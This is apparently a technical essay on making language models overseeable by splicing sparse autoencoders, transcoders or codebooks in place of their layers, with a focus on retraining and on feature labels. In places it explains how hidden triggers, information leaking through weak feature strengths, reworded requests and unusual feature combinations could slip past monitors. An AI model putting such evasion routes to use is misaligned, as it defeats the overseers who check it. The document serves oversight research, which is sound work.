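The researchers trained 32 transcoders, one for each MLP in 16 of the model's 57 blocks. Each of these blocks has one MLP for the image and another for the text prompt. The researchers then replaced all 32 MLPs at once, computed attention and normalisation as usual, and generated pictures for 512 prompts with no error correction. Measured separately, the text transcoders missed at most about 1% of the variance in the MLP outputs, while the image transcoders missed between 4% and 30%.

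The researchers compared the final latents, the compressed form of the picture that a decoder turns into pixels. The mean cosine similarity between the replacement's latents and the original's was 0.784. For two vectors of equal length, this means their difference is about two-thirds as long as either vector. The replacement reproduced much of the original's result but was far from an exact copy, even though about 70% of the blocks were unchanged.

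Cosine similarity can't show whether the new pictures are worse. A picture of a cat facing left could have very different latents from the original, where the cat faced right, and still be a good picture. A low score could also reflect distorted objects or a failure to follow the prompt. To tell these cases apart, people would have to rate pictures from the full replacement for quality and for how well they fit the prompt.

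*DifFRACT* includes a large set of human ratings from experiments that changed particular features, for instance to make a stop sign white or to remove a cat. In those experiments, transcoders replaced only the MLPs that contained the changed features, and the rest of the network was the original. The ratings and the pictures in the case studies therefore show how well the features work as controls on FLUX, not what a full replacement would generate.

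## Retraining to recover the lost capability

Most of the substitutes described so far were trained only to copy activations, and the original layers around them never adapted to their errors. A developer who wanted to deploy a replacement would keep training to reduce the rise in loss caused by splicing it in.

The developer can train the substitute, the original layers around it, or both at once. Training recovers some of the lost capability, but it also rewards the network for using its features in ways their labels don't describe.

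### Training a sparse autoencoder on the model's output

The loss for an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) ignores how later layers use the activation it reconstructs. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed the objective. They spliced an SAE into the residual stream of GPT-2 small, ran the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and trained only the SAE to minimise

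$$KL(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|c\|_1$$

Here $y$ is the original model's output distribution, $\hat{y}$ is the distribution with the splice in place, and the second term penalises feature activity as before. A reconstruction error now adds to the loss only to the extent that it changes the prediction.

The table gives the gap in nats at three layers, with the average number of active features in brackets. The last column is for a variant explained below.

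| Layer | Ordinary SAE | Trained on KL | KL plus later activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18) | 0.043 (19) | 0.039 (18) |
| 6 | 0.228 (43) | 0.099 (40) | 0.124 (37) |
| 10 | 0.202 (75) | 0.131 (62) | 0.144 (70) |

At layer 6, with the same number of active features, the gap under the new objective was less than 45% of the ordinary SAE's. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but the extra computing doesn't explain the improvement, because training the ordinary SAE on twice the data or with a larger dictionary made no noticeable difference.

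KL training has a drawback, which is that many different internal routes lead to the same output. In the layers after the splice, activations were much further from the original's than with an ordinary SAE. Two SAEs trained on KL from different random starts also learned quite different features. Braun and colleagues worried that such an SAE might exploit a transformation in a later layer that the original model uses for something else, or never uses. They therefore added a third term to the loss:

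$$\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\big\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\big\|^2$$

The training loss penalises the distance between the new activations $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ and the original ones $a^{(k)}$ at every layer $k$ after the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This penalty kept most of the gain, brought the later activations about as close to the originals as an ordinary SAE does, and made the features similar across random initialisations.

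A replacement model must compute its answers the same way as the original if researchers use it to explain the original, but not if an operator runs it in the original's place, since the replacement then produces the answers. But if the replacement's features depend on its random initialization, an overseer has less reason to think that each feature represents a real concept.

### A short fine-tune at the end

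Training on KL throughout takes a lot of compute because each step requires running both the original model and the spliced one, then passing gradients back through the network. It also rules out some common ways to save compute, such as computing activations once and reusing them for several SAEs. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) estimates that collecting activations could take up to 48 times as much compute.

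Karvonen instead trained SAEs on squared error for most of the run and brought in KL only for the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5 and 10% of a typical training budget. The fine-tuning loss was

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha_{KL}\,KL\big), \qquad \alpha_{KL} = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{KL}$$

with $\alpha_{KL}$ recomputed for every batch, so that the two parts always have equal size. Without this adjustment they can differ by a factor of between 50 and 1,000, depending on the model and the layer.

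The fine-tune cut the gap by 20 to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat training with KL from the start when 40, 80 or 160 features were active per token. It also took about half the time. With 20 active features, it did worse and hadn't converged. Very sparse SAEs, which are the easiest for an overseer to read, may therefore need a longer fine-tune.

### Adapting the layers around the SAE

One can also leave the SAE alone and train the host model, meaning the original layers on either side of it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to do this. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction:

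$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has only a few columns and $A$ has the same number of rows (16 in the version Karvonen tested), so the correction has far fewer weights than $W$. Chen, Engels and Tegmark introduced this use of LoRA in 2025. They trained the corrections to bring the spliced model's output close to the original's, and cut the gap by 30 to 55%. They report that the method also works with several SAEs at once and doesn't harm general capabilities. The result with several SAEs is more relevant to a full replacement, because the layers between them can learn to tolerate errors from earlier SAEs. For a deployment decision, the relevant benchmark scores compare the adapted model, with every SAE in place, to the original.

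The two ranges come from different sets of SAEs. When Karvonen compared the methods on one SAE in Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting all the model's layers. Adapting only the layers after the SAE did much worse.

Nobody needs to preserve the original model in deployment, so changing it is less of a concern than in interpretability research, where researchers often dislike changing the model they want to explain. But although the features keep their directions, retraining earlier layers can change when each feature is active, and retraining later layers can change what it does. An overseer would therefore have to check the feature labels again after every round of adaptation.

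### Why the gains don't add up

If these methods fixed separate problems, a developer could apply them in turn. Three methods that each halved the gap would leave an eighth of it. Karvonen found that combining them gained very little. One of the tests inserted a small linear correction after the SAE:

$$\hat{x} \leftarrow \hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$$

$U$ and $V$ are thin matrices, as in LoRA. Adding them without fine-tuning the SAE gave roughly 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning it, and so did adding a small two-layer network in the same place. Neither helped much when added after fine-tuning.

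Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share one easily corrected source of error, and that each method mostly removes it. A further experiment supports this. A rank-2 correction to the SAE's own weights, which can change each large matrix only along two directions, gave more than half the benefit of retraining all the weights. The recoverable loss seems more likely to come from a systematic distortion in a few directions that later layers are sensitive to, though Karvonen doesn't identify it, than from thousands of missing rare concepts. If so many concepts were missing, such a small correction could hardly have recovered half of the loss.

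The rest of the gap may be harder to close. Layers after the SAE receive only its reconstruction, so training them cannot recover information that the SAE has dropped. Layers before it can adapt by putting the needed information into features that the SAE has. This may partly explain why adapting every layer worked better than adapting only the later ones.

Even so, closing half of a loss gap can greatly increase the equivalent training compute. With Gao and colleagues' SAE inserted, GPT-4 had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of its compute. On the illustrative scaling curve used earlier, with an exponent of 0.15, closing 20% of the gap would raise that 10% to about 15%, and closing 50% would raise it to about 29%. This assumes that fine-tuning works as well on GPT-4 as on much smaller models.

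Karvonen expects the method to also help replacement models with many substitutes, but tested it only on single SAEs. The linear maps that repair pruned neurons provide related evidence, because they were also trained partly on KL divergence, with every layer replaced.

### Pretraining with the substitute in place

A more ambitious idea is to train the network from the start with the interpretable replacements in its forward pass. A reader of Dunefsky and colleagues' work on transcoders proposed this in 2024, by analogy with quantisation-aware training.

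Quantisation stores a network's weights with fewer bits so that the network takes less memory. Rounding the weights to very few bits after training can ruin the network. Quantisation-aware training rounds them in every forward pass during training but applies the updates to a full-precision copy, so the network learns weights that still work after rounding. In the proposal, the MLPs are the full-precision copy and the transcoders are the rounded version. A training step on an input $x$ to one layer would go roughly like this:

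1. Run the network with the transcoder's output $T(x)$ in place of the MLP's output $M(x)$, and compute the next-token loss.
2. Update the MLP as if it had produced $T(x)$ itself.
3. Update the transcoder to bring $T(x)$ closer to $M(x)$.

At the end, the developer would discard the MLPs and keep the transcoders.

One of the transcoders' creators raised three difficulties. Nobody knew how a transcoder would behave while imitating an MLP that was still changing. Using many transcoders at once badly damages the model, but using one at a time would mean restarting the forward pass for each layer. Transcoders trained to predict tokens might also return to superposition and stop being interpretable.

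The proposer agreed that the moving target was the main technical problem, but thought the damage from using many transcoders was less worrying. The proposer compared it to extreme rounding, which also wrecks a network that hasn't trained for it, and which quantisation-aware training largely makes tolerable. On interpretability, the proposer replied that the transcoder would be trained only to match its MLP, so the next-token loss would never act on it directly. The transcoders' creator accepted this reply and said the remaining questions were mostly about engineering.

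The last argument seems to overlook that the next-token loss still changes the MLPs, pushing them towards functions whose sparse imitations predict well. If prediction improves when one feature represents two concepts, training can move an MLP towards a function whose best sparse imitation has such a feature, and the transcoder will learn that feature by copying the MLP faithfully. Dunefsky had earlier tried training transcoders with an extra penalty meant to give their features sparse connections to an SAE's features, and many of the resulting features were polysemantic. That experiment had a different aim, but it shows that an added objective can reduce interpretability.

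The analogy to quantization is also imperfect because a transcoder learns only to match its MLP's output, so it may respond quite differently to small input changes. Rounding a weight slightly usually leaves a layer's response to such changes almost the same, so the full-precision copy gives useful gradients. If gradients pass back through the MLP while the forward pass uses the transcoder, earlier layers may receive updates that don't improve the network with the transcoder in it.

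*SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* describes a small experiment in which researchers trained a four-layer, character-level model on Shakespeare together with an SAE before and after every layer. They added the SAEs' reconstruction and sparsity losses to the next-token loss, but the model still passed its original activations forward during training, not the SAEs' reconstructions. They then trained new SAEs on the finished model. At most layers, splicing these in raised the loss less than splicing SAEs into an ordinarily trained model, and the combined increase from splicing at every layer was also smaller. Without SAEs spliced in, the regularized model predicted slightly better than the ordinary one, perhaps because the added losses reduced overfitting on such a small dataset.

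The added losses can fall without the model becoming easier to explain. For example, a model can lower an SAE's squared error by shrinking all its activations, so the researchers measured the error relative to the size of the activations. They acknowledge that a model could also improve its scores by merging several concepts into one feature, although they saw no sign of this. Lai, who ran the experiment, considers it an open problem to train the features and model weights together, without freezing one at a time.

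### Codebooks at every layer

Before that exchange, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, had already trained language models with a sparse bottleneck in the forward pass. Their substitute is a codebook, which is a list of typically 10,000 learned vectors called codes. It compares an activation $a$ with every code $c_i$, picks the $k$ most similar ones, and passes on only their sum:

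$$a \leftarrow \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen codes. SAE features have strengths, but a code is either on or off.

They put codebooks on every attention head, or after every MLP, of an existing model and fine-tuned the model and the codebooks together. The objective was the ordinary next-token loss plus a squared-error term that keeps the codes close to the activations they replace. Choosing codes is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so they passed gradients to the chosen codes as if the choice were fixed. The largest model was Pythia-410M, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles for 20,000 steps, or about 490 million tokens. The ordinary models in the table were fine-tuned on the same articles.

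| Model | Loss (nats) | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebook | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 160M, no codebook | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, 8 codes per head | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, 64 codes per head | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410M, MLP codebooks, 100 codes | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 410M, MLP codebooks, 16 groups of 64 codes | 2.57 | 48.5% |

With eight codes per attention head, the 410M model performed about as well as an ordinary 160M model. With 64 codes, it kept slightly more than half of the original 410M model's advantage over the 160M model. Most full replacements do much worse without retraining, but each of these models has codebooks on only one kind of sublayer. The codebooks also leave the residual stream intact, so information can bypass them.

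Recovering accuracy depended heavily on training the host model as well as the codebooks. In a test with artificial number sequences, where each number has ten allowed successors, a four-layer model with attention codebooks made valid transitions 96.4% of the time. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the host and trained only the codebooks on the same loss, the rate fell to 58.5%. On Wikipedia text, freezing the host lowered next-token accuracy from 46.2% to 31.2%, but the frozen model also couldn't adapt to Wikipedia's style.

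Part of the improvement came from letting more information through. Choosing $k$ of $C$ codes can convey at most $\log_2\binom{C}{k}$ bits, which is 91 bits for eight codes out of 10,000 and 804 bits for 100. A vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each holds 16,384 bits. The grouped version splits the MLP's output into 16 pieces and gives each piece its own codebook. If each codebook has 10,000 codes, the limit rises to almost 8,900 bits, 11 times the limit for 100 ungrouped codes. But the grouped version has 1,024 active codes per MLP, which is a lot for an overseer to read. It also trained with a higher learning rate on the codes, so the extra information may not account for the whole gain.

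The codebooks also slow the model down. Even with a fast search for the most similar codes, the 410M model generated about half as many tokens per second as the original.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) builds on this idea by putting a sparse bottleneck at every layer during training, so there is no finished original to imitate. A learned dictionary at every layer would take too much memory, so the design uses a fixed algebraic one whose directions are mathematically guaranteed to overlap only slightly. A hierarchical selection step avoids computing most of the features. According to the paper, this design reduces the extra memory and computation of sparse training to a "manageable interpretability tax".

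In this design, later computation acts only on features that pass through the bottleneck, so there is no reconstruction error to discard and no question about whether the model uses the features. The model still loses some capability, but this loss has to be measured differently, by comparing the model with an ordinary one trained on the same budget. The design also doesn't guarantee that the features are labeled correctly.

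### Whether the features keep their meaning

Researchers have studied this problem for years in concept bottleneck models. These are networks that first estimate a set of concepts chosen by people, such as "red wings", and then use only those estimates to give an answer, such as the species of a bird. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as the case where

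$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

$I$ measures how many bits of information one variable gives about another, $Y$ is the answer, $C_i$ is the true value of the concept and $\hat{C}_i$ is the network's estimate. Suppose two equally common species both have red wings, so $C_i$ gives no information about which one a picture shows. If the network estimates 0.93 for one species and 0.97 for the other, $\hat{C}_i$ provides the full one bit needed to tell them apart, even though a person would read both values as "yes" for red wings.

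Leakage occurs in networks with accurate concept estimates, according to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). The paper measures leakage by training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the network's estimates, starting with the concepts least related to the answer. If the classifier trained on the estimates does better, the estimates contain information that the true concepts don't. This test is harder to apply to an SAE because its features have no true values. People or a language model would first have to decide how active each feature should be from its label alone.

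When LoRA adapters come before an SAE that doesn't fix the number of active features, training can increase that number, which gives the later layers more information. Karvonen describes this as a way for the model to "cheat". The usual remedy is to adapt the whole model only around TopK SAEs, which fix that number, but training can still change which features are active and how strongly.

Feature strengths could carry more information than the choice of which features are active. Choosing 64 active features out of 16,384 conveys at most about 600 bits. If each strength is a 16-bit number, the strengths could carry up to 1,024 more bits, and labels rarely mention exact strengths. One remedy is to round the strengths. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes "hard" concept bottleneck models, which reduce each concept to yes or no before using it. Codebooks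 do much the same for language models. Tamkin and colleagues prefer codes that are only on or off, in part because weakly active neurons could "smuggle" information between layers.

The results suggest that many codes kept a clear meaning after the whole model was trained with them in place. In the number-sequence task, codes for particular states identified those states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best matching neurons. Codes also had the expected effects. For example, turning on football codes in the Wikipedia model raised the share of generated texts about football from 7.5% to 95%.

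But they chose those topic codes by hand, and other codes had no discernible pattern. One code that seemed to track fighting could be active on the word "the" and inactive on "quarrel" next to it. In the number-sequence model, codes also became less specific in later layers. States that shared a code tended to have similar next tokens, so the codes seem to have shifted from identifying the input towards representing the next-token prediction. A label based on the inputs that activate a code would therefore describe it less accurately in later layers, even if the code had no hidden content.

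The evidence on fine-tuned SAEs is mixed. Braun and colleagues found no loss of interpretability when the training objective included later activations. At two of three layers, the resulting features scored better than those of an ordinary SAE with a similar gap. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they scored each label by how well it predicted the feature's activity. But they used only examples on which the feature was highly active, so the test would miss information carried by weak activity.

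Karvonen used a broader set of tests called SAEBench. After the short fine-tune, SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were better at detecting known concepts with single features and at changing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. But they were worse at removing a misleading association from a classifier. TopK SAEs changed less and roughly in the opposite direction, getting better at removing the misleading association and worse at changing single facts. SAEs trained on KL from the start did notably worse on several tests than SAEs with a similar gap that were trained mostly on squared error.

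Karvonen suggests that the consecutive text used in KL training may be the cause, because ordinary SAE training shuffles its examples. Larger batches should reduce that problem, but increasing the batch size from 2 to 32 in the short fine-tune made no significant difference. Karvonen also suggests that end-to-end SAEs may represent the model's computation more faithfully, and that this computation may be harder to interpret. None of these tests specifically checks for content that a label omits.

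In three of the four SAEs that Karvonen examined, fine-tuning changed the decoder, which determines what a feature adds to the model's activations, more than the encoder, which determines when the feature is active. Labels usually describe when a feature is active, so a label could still pass its usual test after the feature's effect on the model had changed.

A replacement model can behave well as a whole even if some substitutes no longer perform the function of the layers they replaced. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) tests for this in sparse adapters that imitate a reasoning model, by mixing adapter layers with the reasoning model's own layers and measuring how far the output moves from the original. With the full training objective, the mixtures were always closer to the reasoning model than the version with adapters throughout. Without the bridging loss, one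 term of that objective, the internal activations still looked accurate but the mixtures became much worse.

Retraining can also bring back behaviour that the splice had removed, since most of these methods train the replacement to match the original model's output. If the retraining text contains a hidden trigger from the original, the loss will push the replacement to respond as the original did, possibly through features with harmless labels. A developer could filter the text, or train on the true next token instead of the original's output, but can't filter out a trigger that nobody has identified.

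A developer could check for drift by measuring, before and after retraining, how much the loss rises when every feature's strength is rounded to a few levels. If rounding raises the loss much more after retraining, the model has probably started to rely on fine differences in strength that no label describes. This check would not detect information carried by unusual combinations of features. Detecting that would require comparing the features' effects with their labels.

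## What an overseer gains when the unexplained remainder is removed

In exchange for the lost capability, an operator gets one guarantee. Take a sparse autoencoder (SAE) spliced into the residual stream at every token position, which is the simplest complete cut. Let $c_t$ be the list of feature strengths at position $t$, nearly all of them zero. The layers after the SAE receive

$$\hat{x}_t = D\,c_t + b$$

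where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $b$ is a constant. These layers get no other information about what the text says, so

$$P(\text{next token}) = G(c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_T)$$

where $G$ stands for the remaining layers. If two texts produce the same features at the same strengths at every position, the model has to give the same probabilities after both.

The guarantee follows from the wiring alone, so it holds even for an untrained SAE whose features mean nothing. Despite the guarantee, the earlier layers may activate a feature for reasons that nobody understands, and $G$ may do anything with it.

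### Monitoring, editing and checking

When an SAE runs alongside the original model without replacing its activations, two requests can activate the same features at the same strengths and still get different answers, because the unexplained remainder can differ. This can't happen if the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at a complete cut, and a log of every active feature and its strength then records everything that passes through the cut.

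Ameisen and colleagues describe a case in which someone asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. In their graph of the computation, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. If the substitutes had formed a complete cut and nobody had added the errors back, the information behind the refusal would either have appeared in the feature list or never reached the refusal features.

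Rewording a request can also mislead an overseer who reads only the strongest features. In an example from *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, the strongest features on a request first relate to cultivating a pathogen. After a slight change of wording they relate to workplace culture, and an auditor who relies on them lets the request through. The original model may still represent the request correctly. If the unexplained remainder is completely removed, the later layers receive only the features, so either they process the request as one about workplaces or the pathogen meaning reaches them through weaker features. An overseer therefore has to look at all the active features. The paper compared only the top 20, after searching for rewordings that changed them. When a language model rephrased the sentence, an average of about 14 of an SAE's top 20 features stayed in the top 20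 on Gemma 2 2B, and about five did on GPT-2. Some of this instability comes from the original model, since GPT-2's own next-token prediction changed on 21% of the one-word substitutions.

Removing the whole remainder also makes edits more dependable. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, report that behaviour blocked at the feature level can persist through the SAE's remainder, which their setup kept in place. When the operator discards the remainder, a deleted feature can't return by that route, but similar features can still do the same job. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. To suppress even this one word, an operator would have to find the whole family of features.

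The split between related features is sometimes arbitrary. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to diagnose the 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. One of them found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked accurate when read separately. Only someone who compared the two features would learn that deleting the first doesn't remove the one for "state".

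Checking the list item by item is at least a finite job. Kim and colleagues' experts took 45 to 65 seconds to make a typical judgement about one feature. At a minute each, 16,384 features would take one person 273 hours, or about seven working weeks. The 30 million features that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku would take around 250 working years. Language models can label features much more cheaply. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of its method at $200 per million features. Labelling all 30 million would therefore cost $6,000, so price is no obstacle if the labels are good enough.

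The overseer also has to pay attention to inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that other features switch off when the model recognises a name. If this happens by mistake, the model may invent an answer because a "can't answer" feature stayed at zero. The overseer can detect this from the list of active features only by knowing which absences to look for.

### How much can pass through the features

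A rough count shows how much narrower the channel becomes. At 16 bits per number, one activation in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream holds

$$2{,}304 \times 16 = 36{,}864 \text{ bits}$$

An SAE with 64 of 16,384 features active can pass at most about 1,600 bits, the sum of the 600 bits calculated earlier for the choice of features and the 1,024 for their strengths. That is about 4% of the original capacity, but identifying one token in a vocabulary of 256,000 takes only 18 bits, so the features at a single position could in principle encode about 90 tokens. A hidden trigger needs only one bit to switch a model between normal behaviour and sabotage, and no practical amount of narrowing gets a useful channel below that.

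Fine differences in feature strength could carry unlabelled content, as they do in concept bottleneck models. Ordinary SAE training doesn't push the network to encode information this way, because the original's weights stay fixed. Retraining the network around the SAE can change what features mean, which makes such encoding more plausible. Rounding every strength to four levels would cut the total to about 730 bits and remove this channel, but it would reduce accuracy somewhat.

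Weak activations are a more ordinary way for information to pass through the model without being captured by feature labels. Ameisen and colleagues note that features are often polysemantic when their activations are small. A feature that represents court cases at full strength may respond to dates or numbered lists at a tenth of that strength, and later layers receive those weak activations too.

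Counting bits also doesn't settle which signals a cut removes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) works out an idealised case in which an activation consists of one distinct cue, lying along a single direction, plus variation spread evenly over many others. If an SAE keeps the $K$ strongest features, the cue survives whenever it is strong enough to be among them. Of the variation spread over $k$ directions, the SAE captures a share of at most

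$$\frac{K \log k}{k}$$

With 64 active features and 2,304 directions, this is about a fifth. The proof assumes perpendicular features, which real ones aren't, but removing the remainder probably still removes diffuse signals well and strong, simple ones poorly. If a hidden trigger works through one strong direction, the SAE will most likely learn a feature for it and pass it on. The overseer still benefits, because the trigger is then in the list of features, where someone might recognise it.

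### Faithfulness to the original

A substitute is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its outputs in the same way as the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a tiny example of an unfaithful one at Anthropic. The original takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, which it can do exactly with two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

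A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs finds these same neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs copies of a single point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, and the transcoder learned an extra feature:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

This feature detects $p$ and outputs $p$. Optimizing for sparsity favours it because it replaces three active features with one. The replacement's output on $p$ is correct, but the original network doesn't treat $p$ specially.

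The two mechanisms give different outputs on inputs near $p$. With the made-up values $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and the other features inactive, the extra feature has strength $3 - 2 = 1$ on $p$, and the first three outputs are correctly 1. If the first input drops to 0.9, the strength and all three outputs drop to 0.9, although the second and third outputs should stay at 1.

Anyone who used this transcoder to explain the original model would wrongly conclude that the original had memorised $p$. When the transcoder is deployed in its place, the system that answers users does contain a memorised point, and an overseer who reads the feature correctly will learn about it. The bad outputs near $p$ remain, but they are now a performance problem.

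Olah calls the note preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in all of it. He also points out that a transcoder has to match the original model after every layer, which limits how much its mechanism can differ from the original's. In the toy model, penalising the difference between the two Jacobians (which measure how much each output changes with each input) removed the memorised feature.

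Larger models show signs of the same problem. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes transcoders trained from different random starts. Only some 16,500 of about 128,000 features had a close match in a second run, and those accounted for 22% of all activations. Most of such a transcoder's activity therefore reflects one of several ways to fit the data. Ameisen and colleagues nudged features in both their error-corrected replacement and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the agreement got worse with every further layer.

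An operator can't treat evidence about the original as evidence about the replacement. Two teams could start from the same model and deploy replacements with largely different features, so each team would need its own labels and tests.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a thought experiment in which a substitute shows the same safe features for every input. Run alongside the original model, this substitute would be dangerous, because an overseer would see only safe features whatever the original was computing. If it completely replaced the original, the output would not depend on what the user wrote, and the operator would notice within minutes.

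A deployed replacement needs feature labels that describe it accurately. Researchers usually write labels from the original model's activations. This works for a single SAE, but when every layer is replaced, features in later layers may activate on different text, so researchers have to collect the examples again from the replacement's own runs.

### Whether the labels are good enough

In Paulo and colleagues' method, Llama 3.1 70B labeled a feature by reading 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and writing a description. A scoring model then received the description and new passages. In the detection test, it had to pick out the passages that activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, it had to say whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the feature. Guessing scores about 0.5 on either test.

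Both tests concern when a feature is active, but an overseer often cares more about what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words related to reputation but is active in contexts with no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6, barely better than guessing. For such features, they suggest instead measuring how much easier it is to guess the label from text the model writes with the feature turned up than from text it writes without that change.

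Labels also depend on which examples they are based on. Labels based only on the strongest activations tend to be crisp and to fit those examples, but they fail to describe the rest of the range. Examples from the whole range can produce a label so broad that it is uninformative. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured how well a language model could tell one unit's activating examples from another's. Pruned neurons did about as well as transcoder features at the top of the range, but their scores dropped noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores when the examples came from the whole range. With a small trained correction, the pruned neurons had stayed closer to the original's output than transcoders did, so the better substitute for deployment seems to be harder to label.

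A label can also give an overseer false confidence even if it is accurate whenever the feature is active. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) takes passages that activate a feature, has a language model write similar ones, and counts how many of the new passages activate it. Some features with a clear meaning activated on only a modest share of the new passages. An alarm based on such a feature would miss many of the cases its label describes.

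Overseers can't rely on scores alone to decide which feature labels to trust, because the scores can change with the random selection of example passages. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, where 0.75 or more is good and less than 0.5 is poor. When only the selection of passages changed, detection had a reliability of 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on a larger model, Apertus-8B, while the reliability of simulation (predicting the feature's strength on each token) was slightly below zero. For both tests, the ten best features under one selection were hardly more likely than chance to be among the ten best under another. Average scores stayed fairly steady,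 which makes the problem easy to miss. They may be enough for judging a whole dictionary, but an overseer acts on particular features. Scoring each feature on many more passages would presumably help.

Kim and colleagues give the best available estimate of how many features have a usable label. Three language models each described every feature. Each expert judged around a hundred features by hand, and a classifier then extended the judgements to the rest.

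| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgements by hand | 88 | 85 | 106 |
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| No coherent pattern to explain | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Real pattern, but the labels miss it | 801 | 1,430 | 1,410 |
| Arbitrary split of one concept | 57 | 18 | 42 |

Only about half the features had an adequate explanation, and most of the others can't be given a better one because their examples have nothing in common. If these patternless features are active as often as the rest, an overseer looking at 64 active features would be unable to interpret almost 30 of them. The totals are rough, because the classifier did much worse than the experts on a reference set that one of the paper's authors compiled with a language model's help. But all three experts agreed on the main problem. Automatic scores would have hidden it, since a procedure that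 used only these scores accepted 58% of the patternless features in the reference set as well explained.

Labelling can also miss rare features. Paulo and colleagues ran a 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens, and 15% of the features in a typical layer were never active. On text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%. A feature that is never active during labelling gets no label, and it could be the one that responds to a rare trigger.

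Once the unexplained remainder is completely removed, the operator can delete every feature that lacks a good label and run the model on what is left, which monitoring the original model doesn't allow. Deleting features that were never active on a large and varied body of text should have little effect on everyday use, and it would disable any trigger that depended on them. Deleting the patternless features as well could greatly reduce performance, since they make up nearly half the dictionary, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

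Even the good labels are approximate. Ameisen and colleagues say their interpretations of features are typically "much too coarse" to account for exactly when the features are active. They learned this partly by plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. One feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, though ordinary text examples had led them to label it as a feature for sums ending in 5. Their models also have dozens of slightly different refusal features, and nobody can make a table of every input that might activate those.

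Replacing labels with whole sentences wouldn't solve the problem. Šekrst and Geld discuss Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, in which one copy of a model turns an activation into a few phrases of English and another copy turns the phrases back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation replaced the original, only what the readable text conveyed would get through. But the second copy needs just enough detail to identify the activation, and a sentence can provide that while being wrong about what the activation does. Anthropic's autoencoders recover 60 to 80% of the variance, but that figure measures how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals, so it can't be used to check whether the English is true.

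### Features in combination

Accurate labels for each of 64 features don't explain what the features do together. An urgent tone, a mention of the user's bank and a link to a form are each unremarkable, but together they suggest a phishing message. Each later neuron adds up contributions from all the active features, so many small contributions can matter as much as one large one. If a neuron has a threshold of 2 and each of the 64 features contributes 0.05, the total is 3.2 and the neuron activates. Deleting any single feature leaves 3.15, which is still above the threshold, so someone who tested the features one at a time would conclude that none was responsible.

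In principle, the overseer could read the interactions off the fixed weights that connect transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues looked at these weights for a feature that makes the model say the name of a game. Many of its strongest connections were to features with no apparent relation to games.

Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to interference. Millions of features share a few thousand dimensions, so every feature has some connection to every other, even if the two are never active at the same time. Connections between features that are never active together have no effect on ordinary text. They filter out these connections by weighting each connection by how often and how strongly its two features are active together, and the result is much easier to understand.

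Filtering out connections between features that rarely occur together is sensible for explaining typical behaviour, but an overseer also worries about inputs designed to be unusual. If an attacker finds a text that activates two features which never occurred together before, the connection between them has a real effect, but the filter will have removed it. The filter also tends to remove inhibitory connections, because a feature that reliably switches another one off is rarely active alongside it. Checking every pair of features is feasible, since 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs, but they form roughly $2^{600}$ sets of 64, which is too many to check.

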